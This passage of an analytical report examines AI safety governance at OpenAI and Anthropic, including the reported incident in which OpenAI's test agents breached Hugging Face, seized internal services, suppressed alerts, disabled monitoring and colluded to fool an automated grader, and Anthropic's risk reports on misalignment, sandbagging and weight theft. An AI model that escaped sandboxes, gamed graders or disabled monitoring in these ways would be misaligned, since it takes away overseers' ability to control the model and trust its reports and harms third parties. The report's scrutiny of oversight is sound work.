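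The public learns almost nothing from the committee directly. OpenAI has not published the 2024 board resolution that defines its authority, and the two delays became public only because of a lawsuit. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to explain when and how the committee has used its powers, and whether it reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. The corporation's first annual report on its mission was due around the end of October 2026. But the memorandum requires only evidence of "progress toward its mission", so OpenAI could fill the report with grants and medical research and still argue that it had complied.

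Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of why the committee delayed a model might describe a weakness that attackers could use. The attorneys general can also ask questions in private. Senior managers have agreed to be available to the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of another foundation committee have agreed to be available twice a year. In November OpenAI added a different kind of check by letting METR and three other organisations send assessors into the company, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced.

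The committee could still publish a yearly count of its decisions, and so could Google's reviewers. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". So far, outsiders have little more than Kolter's testimony for judging the committee that way.

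## OpenAI's safety oversight after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can act only on what it is told, and several warnings about the agents seem to have reached only people well below board level.

### The warnings before the breach

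According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, staff had three chances to catch the problem before the agents got into Hugging Face on 11 July, and a fourth warning came after the damage was done.

| Date | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no response |
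| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service | Staff took the service offline, closed the known holes and let hacking tests resume on 7 July |
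| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials | Staff began stopping the tests and connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The June decision to let the test continue looks worst in hindsight, because the responders had already worked out that agents were using a message board and moving through the network. The mistake may have been easy to make at the time, since scanning a network can look like a normal part of the task in a hacking test.

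The failure to pass the information on to leaders is harder to excuse. An internal team had seen the message board in May, and responders had seen it in June, but on 5 July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know that it existed or understand why it mattered. Their staff treated the takeover as a security fault and fixed it within about a day, but nobody seems to have asked why the agents kept attacking the company's own systems.

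Hugging Face noticed the breach first and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July was about a separate attack, in which agents were taking over part of OpenAI's own network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. Without that second attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to realise that its own agents were behind the breach Hugging Face had announced.

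OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement in the breach on 21 July, a day after making the connection. It wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and did not mention the earlier warnings, which became public five weeks later.

### What the committee heard

In its main statements on the breach, OpenAI does not give the date on which either the committee or the Safety Advisory Group, the staff council that judges risks and safeguards, first heard about the agents. OpenAI said in its 21 July disclosure that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on the restrictions it was introducing. On 24 July, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review. On 28 July, OpenAI added that it would take the matter to both bodies once the review was complete.

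The technical report ends with a short paragraph on the two bodies. OpenAI wrote that the investigation and the fixes had gone through its "established safety governance processes" and described what each body does in general. It did not report any questions that either body asked or any changes that either demanded.

The committee therefore probably knew promptly, within a day or two of the discovery. It is very unlikely to have known about the message board earlier, because even the leaders running the incident response did not know about it then.

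The release process would not have brought the problem to the committee either, because the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, therefore did not apply. The agents were taking a routine test, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models at its highest danger level. Kolter's access to the directors' information would not have helped if nobody had told the directors about the problem.

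Having its own staff might have helped the committee. Anyone who read the security team's records in early July could have asked why agents had attacked the same internal service twice in ten days, and whether it was wise to restart the tests. The staff might also have missed the problem, as the specialists did. Without them, the committee depended on the same managers who had not connected the warnings.

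### What OpenAI admitted and changed

OpenAI published two accounts of the breach on 26 August. The technical report said that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post by the company, said that they "should have". In the post, OpenAI also admitted that weaknesses in how staff responded to and escalated early warnings had contributed to the breach.

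OpenAI also admitted that it already had systems to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but did not run them on these tests. It estimated that the current version of these systems would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The company now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, uses tools during testing or training by trial and error. OpenAI said the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. For the most serious alerts, the system pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work, whereas in June responders needed a reason to stop a test.

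OpenAI also promised rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. These rules address what went wrong in May and June, though OpenAI was still writing some of them in August. The published outline covers staff and teams but does not set a level of severity at which the committee must hear about an incident. Warnings could therefore move through the company faster and still reach the directors only if an executive chooses to pass them on.

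On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the test that had led to the breach, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the internal model and others derived from it. Staff had reported the whole family of models shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July they found another version and shut that down too. OpenAI also paused trial-and-error training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Axios reported in late August that the company was delaying the release of Astra. OpenAI did not disclose who made these decisions or whether the committee asked the company to do more.

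### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

OpenAI brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. The three received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine researchers in some depth.

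METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms:

- OpenAI set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later, so the warning in May was out of scope.
- The investigators looked at how the agents behaved. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes.
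- They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work. METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions had gone.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their choices in drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions.

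METR and Redwood's work still improved the public account. In July OpenAI had described agents going to extreme lengths to steal test answers. METR and Redwood found that the agents had learned to produce the answers within hours. Most of the roughly 700 agents in the attack seemed to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A committee that had heard only OpenAI's explanation might have asked for better protection of the answers, although the more worrying problem was agents working together to deceive whoever graded them.

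The investigators' remit did not cover people's decisions. No outsider examined why the on-call staff let the test continue in June, or why the leaders did not know about the message board. CrowdStrike, a security company, checked OpenAI's key findings, but it was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers. OpenAI reviewed its own response internally and had not finished in August.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review future inquiries into the worst incidents, with more access, including the ability to run the models and analyse their training data. This access would help explain why agents misbehave. An investigator would also need internal messages, incident records and interviews with decision-makers to find out why managers missed the misbehaviour.

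### The Preparedness team

At the end of July, while OpenAI was investigating the breach, it shut down its Preparedness team, according to the Financial Times. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic dangers and designed ways to contain them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams took over its duties, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. No one appeared to have lost their job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

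OpenAI described the change as streamlining. On 18 August it denied having closed the team, and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. OpenAI and the newspaper largely agree on who does the work but disagree on whether those people still make up a team.

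It was OpenAI's second safety reorganisation of the summer. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported on 11 July that Johannes Heidecke was leaving as head of safety and that OpenAI was merging safety with research under a new vice president. The agents got into Hugging Face the same day, but OpenAI did not yet know about the breach, so the merger can't have been a response to it.

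The Next Web makes a fair argument for spreading safety work across teams. A central risk team can end up filing warnings without acting on them, while specialists who sit with the engineers hear about problems sooner. But when the work is spread out, no single team sees the whole problem, which seems the more serious worry after the breach. Different people had noticed different parts of the problem in May, June and July. OpenAI concluded that such incidents do not fit neatly into either safety or security and may need several specialist teams.

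Jain could still combine what the risk leaders know if they all report to her. OpenAI also warned about Astra on 7 August, after the reported closure, so the new arrangement did not stop the company from issuing a warning that went against its own interests. But the committee now relies even more on what one executive hears and passes on.

### The three firings

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company. On 8 October the three published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They wrote to these bodies because all three were responsible for overseeing safety at OpenAI.

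OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not publish the details or link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

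Each of the three gave a different account of what had happened.

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the company was still making up its policies for the investigation as it went along, and he had tried to follow them.
- Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was access to an executive's email. The company had granted the access for recruiting, she said, and the IT department did not remove it when she asked. After opening a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
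- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable. According to the letter, he coordinated this with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

All three denied leaking information about Astra to the press. They had also heard a rumour that someone had shared a board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

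Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. An employer often has good reasons not to publish evidence against former staff, and a company that builds dangerous models has to control its secrets. The three admit to some of the events, such as Wang opening the email, but describe them as harmless or authorised. OpenAI may also have enforced a genuine rule and still frightened people who had nothing to hide. Korbak and colleagues stress this last point, arguing that if behaviour that was normal in September is grounds for dismissal in October, everyone else has to guess what is allowed.

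The fear would matter to the committee even if every firing was justified, because the committee has few ways to learn about problems that managers have missed or played down. Two are employees contacting a director and employees speaking freely to an outside evaluator. Korbak was part of the second route, and Balesni, according to the letter, had been talking to board members. A researcher who saw something strange in a test might now hesitate to do either.

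The letter asked OpenAI to go ahead with its plan to give outside evaluators lasting access, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI met the first request in November, when it gave the outside assessors access. This weakens the suspicion that it wanted to end outside scrutiny.

The company replied publicly to the letter, but none of the three bodies the letter was addressed to did. Although the committee could hardly rule on a personnel dispute in public, it could have asked someone independent of management to review the firings and told staff how to reach its members safely. If it did either in private, the employees who most needed to know may not have heard.

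### The incidents OpenAI disclosed and California's lawsuit

OpenAI kept finding cases as it searched its records. In its 28 July update it reported that agents had used publicly exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more in other tests. In October it disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Both findings are awkward for the committee, because its information about agents comes originally from monitoring.

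These disclosures gave outsiders far more information than most companies offer, but OpenAI decided what to include. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the technical report left out the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents and was less technical than Hugging Face's account.

The attorneys general of 15 states signed a letter demanding transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama sent a subpoena in August, and California sent one on 30 September.

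On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the figures are right, they show how incomplete voluntary disclosure can be, even at a company that was publishing more than usual. They don't prove concealment, because many of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and OpenAI may not have finished examining them.

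Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its tests poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". He wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations, and penalize each defendant $2,500 per violation. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

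OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to its reports, its stronger safeguards and its cooperation with Bonta's office. Some evidence supports its claim that other laboratories have the same problem. Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta had also admitted that their models hacked real systems during testing, and The Decoder reported that METR had documented 44 cases of agents misbehaving at major developers. But other companies' failures do not explain why OpenAI let its tests continue after the alert on 27 June.

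Bonta is relying on state law against unfair business practices and public nuisances. If he wins on the claim that OpenAI's promises were deceptive, companies will have a reason to check that their safety reports match what their staff do, and also a reason to promise less.

The lawsuit names both the business and the OpenAI Foundation, to which the committee belongs. Bonta's investigators can now ask whether and when the committee's members learned about the 80 incidents. Musk's lawsuit revealed the committee's two delays, and this one may reveal when the committee first heard about the agents.

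## Anthropic's trust, scaling policy and risk reports

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic, has the power to elect some of the company's directors. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, it can't hold back a model. For decisions about particular models, Anthropic relies on its executives, a safety framework it has rewritten, and risk reports that outsiders have begun to check. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if safeguards fell behind. In November it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

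### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its charter commits it to developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". But shareholders normally choose the directors of such a company, so directors have little reason to put that purpose ahead of profit. Anthropic set up the Trust to change who chooses the directors.

In 2023 Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T shares, which only the Trust holds. The shares let the Trust elect and remove a growing number of directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, that number is one of five at first, then two, and eventually three. Each step depends on how much time has passed or how much money the company has raised. By April 2026 the Trust had appointed a majority of the directors.

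The Trust has five seats, for people with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic picked the first trustees. The trustees now choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company put it in January 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined. This selection process would make it hard for a company to fill the Trust with its allies. The trustees also have no shares that would lose value if a launch were delayed.

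A large enough supermajority of shareholders can still change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the majority required rises as the Trust gains seats. Anthropic said it allowed this because the Trust is an experiment and might need repair. Critics complained early on that Anthropic had not published the percentages, so outsiders could not tell how many investors it would take to overrule the Trust.

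Going public makes this more important. In 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a US company submits before selling shares to the public. A listing would bring in investors who had no part in the original agreement and may care mostly about the next quarter's results. It could also protect the Trust, since it would be harder for thousands of scattered shareholders to form a supermajority than for a few large backers. Directors elected by the Trust still owe legal duties to the company, so the trustees can't simply order them to vote against a launch.

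### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of making sure the company follows its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The post dates from the first version of the policy in 2023. Under version 2, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and the officer also checked major contracts against the policy.

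Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. The person who judged whether a model was safe enough therefore also helped lead the research that produced it, which put him in both the first and second lines of the Three Lines Model. He had the technical knowledge and standing to stop a release, which a more independent compliance officer might have lacked, but he also had his own reasons to want the model released.

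Employees who think Anthropic is breaking the policy can report it anonymously through an internal channel. The channel is one of several that Anthropic lists among its voluntary commitments. Under version 2, these reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promised to protect people who made them. Complaints about the officer could go to the board instead.

An anonymous channel is most useful for problems that managers do not know about, such as a skipped test. It is less useful when the officer has already approved the decision the employee objects to. A yearly count of reports and the company's responses would show whether staff trust the channel enough to use it.

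### The policy before and after February 2026

The original policy sorted models by danger into AI Safety Levels, each with the safeguards that models at that level would need. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic turned on the third level's protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. It had the protections ready, so the policy did not require it to stop.

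Anthropic had committed to pause if the protections were not ready. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this commitment as covering both development and deployment. The commitment had no exception for falling behind rivals.

Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the whole industry ought to do from what Anthropic plans to do itself. Anthropic's own plans include a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and regular risk reports, with rules on what it may redact and when outsiders review the reports. An appendix deals with competitors. TIME reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The promise would therefore not apply if they believed Anthropic was behind.

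Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". If one careful company stops while three less careful ones carry on, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence over the others. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside Anthropic, thought making such specific commitments had been a mistake and preferred ambitious goals.

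In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz treated the revision as a question of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He noted that Karnofsky did not work at Anthropic when it made that commitment. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She also criticized the old policy for concentrating on future catastrophes and neglecting the harm that chatbots already do.

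Competition is a weak excuse for the change, because Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would let competitors get ahead. Anthropic's better argument is that, if its leaders had concluded they would not really stop, admitting this was more honest than keeping the promise in place until they broke it. But for more than two years, employees, customers and lawmakers had reason to believe the promise. GovAI notes that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for laws in California, New York and Europe.

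The policy has also changed often. Anthropic issued four more versions by 8 July, and Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had replaced fairly simple definitions of its thresholds with more detailed ones. More detail can make a threshold easier to test, but it also makes it harder to compare one report with the next.

Without a promise to pause, outsiders have to judge Anthropic's arguments for going ahead.

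### The August 2026 risk report, claim by claim

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. The 186-page report covers February to July, and its longest chapter is about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic is mainly worried about models it uses internally, which, if misaligned, could tamper with code, steal their own weights or deliberately do poor work on safety research.

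The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims about what a model could do without being caught, whether it would be inclined to do it, and whether anyone would stop it.

| Claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1. The models have strong abilities to act without anyone noticing | Unlikely |
| 2. Misalignment that Anthropic already knows about will do harm | Low expected harm |
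| 3. The models have severe misalignment that affects everything they do and that nobody has found | Very unlikely |
| 4. Undiscovered severe misalignment that appears only in some situations will do harm | Low expected harm |
| 5. Safeguards will prevent catastrophe from the problems in claims 2 and 4 | Likely |
| 6. Safeguards will prevent catastrophe from the problem in claim 3 | Somewhat likely |
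| 7. Anthropic has considered the right threats | Sufficiently |
| 8. Somebody will deliberately build misalignment into a model | Low risk |

Anthropic's argument depends most on Claim 3, because the company has only modest confidence that its safeguards would stop a thoroughly misaligned model. It offers four kinds of evidence for the claim. Earlier models were not thoroughly misaligned. Researchers' experience designing training methods meant to cause problems suggests that undetected severe misalignment is somewhat unlikely. Anthropic also examined how it had trained the models in question and tested their behaviour directly.

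Some of this evidence supports only "somewhat unlikely" by itself. Anthropic reaches "very unlikely" by combining the four kinds of evidence, which works only if they would not all fail for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each would miss a badly misaligned model one time in five. If they fail for unrelated reasons, all four will miss it one time in 625. If they all fail because the model can tell when people are testing it and behaves well only during tests, the chance remains close to one in five.

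Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its list of limitations. Models may recognise tests more often than it believes, may be better at hiding things than it believes, and may change suddenly in their abilities or inclinations as they grow. The argument is therefore organised well enough that a critic can accept most of the report and still reject its conclusion. The weakest step is usually harder to find in Google's and OpenAI's reports.

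Some of the safeguards in claims 5 and 6 monitor what a model has done, while others are meant to block actions beforehand. The second group includes protection of the weights, human review of proposed code changes, and sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to keep a model away from real systems. Readers had good reason to examine the sandboxes closely, because agents had escaped from OpenAI's supposedly isolated tests in July.

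Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low, but higher than for previous models" in its earlier report on Claude Mythos Preview. It later explained in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it had raised the rating because it was less certain after it and others disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic raised the rating while preparing to sell shares, which counts in its favour.

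According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic's report also gave a worse assessment of the risk that its models could help with known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had found a gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. An internal auditor might have found it much sooner.

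Mowshowitz liked that Anthropic estimated both the total risk and the risk it adds to what other companies already create. But he thought it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the main threats, and complained that it sometimes conceded an objection and then carried on as if it had not. The last complaint matters because a risk report's value depends on whether its conclusion changes when a premise weakens.

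### What Anthropic redacted and who reviewed it

Anthropic said it removed text from the public version of the Mythos Preview report that might help people misuse a model or would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit. It showed the removed passages to an internal Stress-Testing Team, whose reviewers can see the full report but work for the company.

Anthropic also had Claude review the misalignment argument. Such a review can be useful because people can check any error the model finds, but Claude's approval would be poor evidence that Claude is safe.

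For METR's external review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. The reviewers could assess Anthropic's reasoning but could not check whether the monitoring logs or test results were as Anthropic described them. They expected different terms in future because Anthropic had since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

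METR had already shown that it would publish criticism of Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the chapter on automated AI research in Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of questions in a survey that asked staff how much they used and benefited from the models. Its own earlier research had shown that people are bad at estimating such things. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. The February report relied heavily on evidence that METR could not assume readers would ever see, including internal test suites and the survey.

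### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined that overlooked possibility in its next, much larger investigation. Between 12 August and 29 October, it had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

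METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear measure of success, such as a program that passes its tests. The estimate may not apply to work where the hard part is choosing the right question. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) made the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

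The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic adapted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
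| The index under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The last figure is the hardest to reconcile with METR's estimate. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that adding Anthropic's recent internal models, which the public can't use, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

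METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but said it was substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated in three steps what this would mean for the people doing the research. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

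First, a model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, any faster progress must come from the methods. If each had contributed half of the earlier progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

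Second, researchers need both labour and computers for experiments. In the simple economic model she uses, the two matter equally, and the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of each. With no extra computers, doubling the speed takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

Third, easy ideas run out sooner when people find them faster. Cotra therefore estimates the present boost to labour at perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve. The two figures are close, but METR had good reasons for criticising Anthropic's earlier staff survey, and a different assumption about the role of computers would change Cotra's estimate considerably.

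### An understated report and missing evidence

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

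The public and private versions of the August report left different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them using METR's account. Anthropic publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it also found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

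The public sentence may have been literally true. But because two was the threshold, a reader would have taken "not yet" to mean that Anthropic had some room left, when the company was unsure whether it had any. Unlike redacting a trade secret, redacting the uncertainty around a threshold changes the reader's view of the risk. Without METR, no outsider would have known about the redaction.

For the November assessment, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up its competitors' work. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and say whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

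Anthropic has a good safety reason for the redactions, since a detailed account of how it sped up its research could help every rival do the same, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. But the same information is worth a lot of money to a company about to sell shares. Safety and commercial interest would both justify the same redactions, so nobody outside can tell which one decided a doubtful case. METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it is unfortunate that other researchers can't interpret it themselves.

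Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the investigation at all. He endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A congressional committee could examine the full evidence in private and, unlike METR, would not need the company's permission to investigate again.

### The threshold Anthropic has met

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and that AI automation, rather than more computing power, be a plausible cause.

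In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, and Cotra concluded from them that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic stated in an amended S-1 on 10 November that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

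That wording lets Anthropic act early without conceding that Cotra is right about its existing models. An early warning based on expectations is sensible because proof may come too late. But if the July models had already crossed the threshold, as METR thought plausible, the declaration came almost four months late. At twice the old speed, that delay would cover almost eight months' worth of progress.

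Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Before February, Anthropic would have had to pause if a model reached a new danger level without the matching safeguards. Now it has to explain in its risk reports why the danger is acceptable, and reviewers can disagree in public. Dario Amodei called on the industry in September to slow down, so Anthropic's leaders clearly take the danger seriously, but the policy lets them decide what to do about it.

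The statement's most immediate effect may be legal, because investors can sue over a misleading share offering. The company's lawyers will have checked each sentence with that in mind. Within three months, Anthropic moved from "not yet" in a risk report to "may imminently" and then "met" in documents for investors. Progress during those months may explain some of the change, but it would still be worrying if investors got a franker answer than readers of the risk report.

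### "Not a safe AI company"

Eight days after the amended filing, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

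The signatories agree on little else. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who campaigns against the race to superintelligence, as well as accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. Some presumably think Anthropic is too reckless, while others think its warnings are hypocritical or self-serving. The group's breadth makes the statement politically powerful but leaves it largely unclear which of Anthropic's practices its members would change.

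METR's findings make it hard to dismiss the charge that Anthropic is racing. Anthropic's defence, which it gave in February, is that stopping alone would leave the frontier to less careful companies. It can add that it gave METR access for eleven weeks, raised its own risk rating, and lost Pentagon contracts because it refused to drop two limits. These are better grounds for trust than most of its rivals can offer. But the statement does not claim that Anthropic is worse than its rivals, and it may be that none of these companies should be racing, including the most careful one.

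Both sides agree that competition is driving the danger, but they disagree about whether a company that joins the race makes it safer or faster. Anthropic's influence on other companies' safety frameworks is evidence that joining makes the race safer. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed supports the view that joining makes it faster. METR attributes most of that speedup to the automation of research, which Anthropic warns about.

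### What the Trust has visibly done

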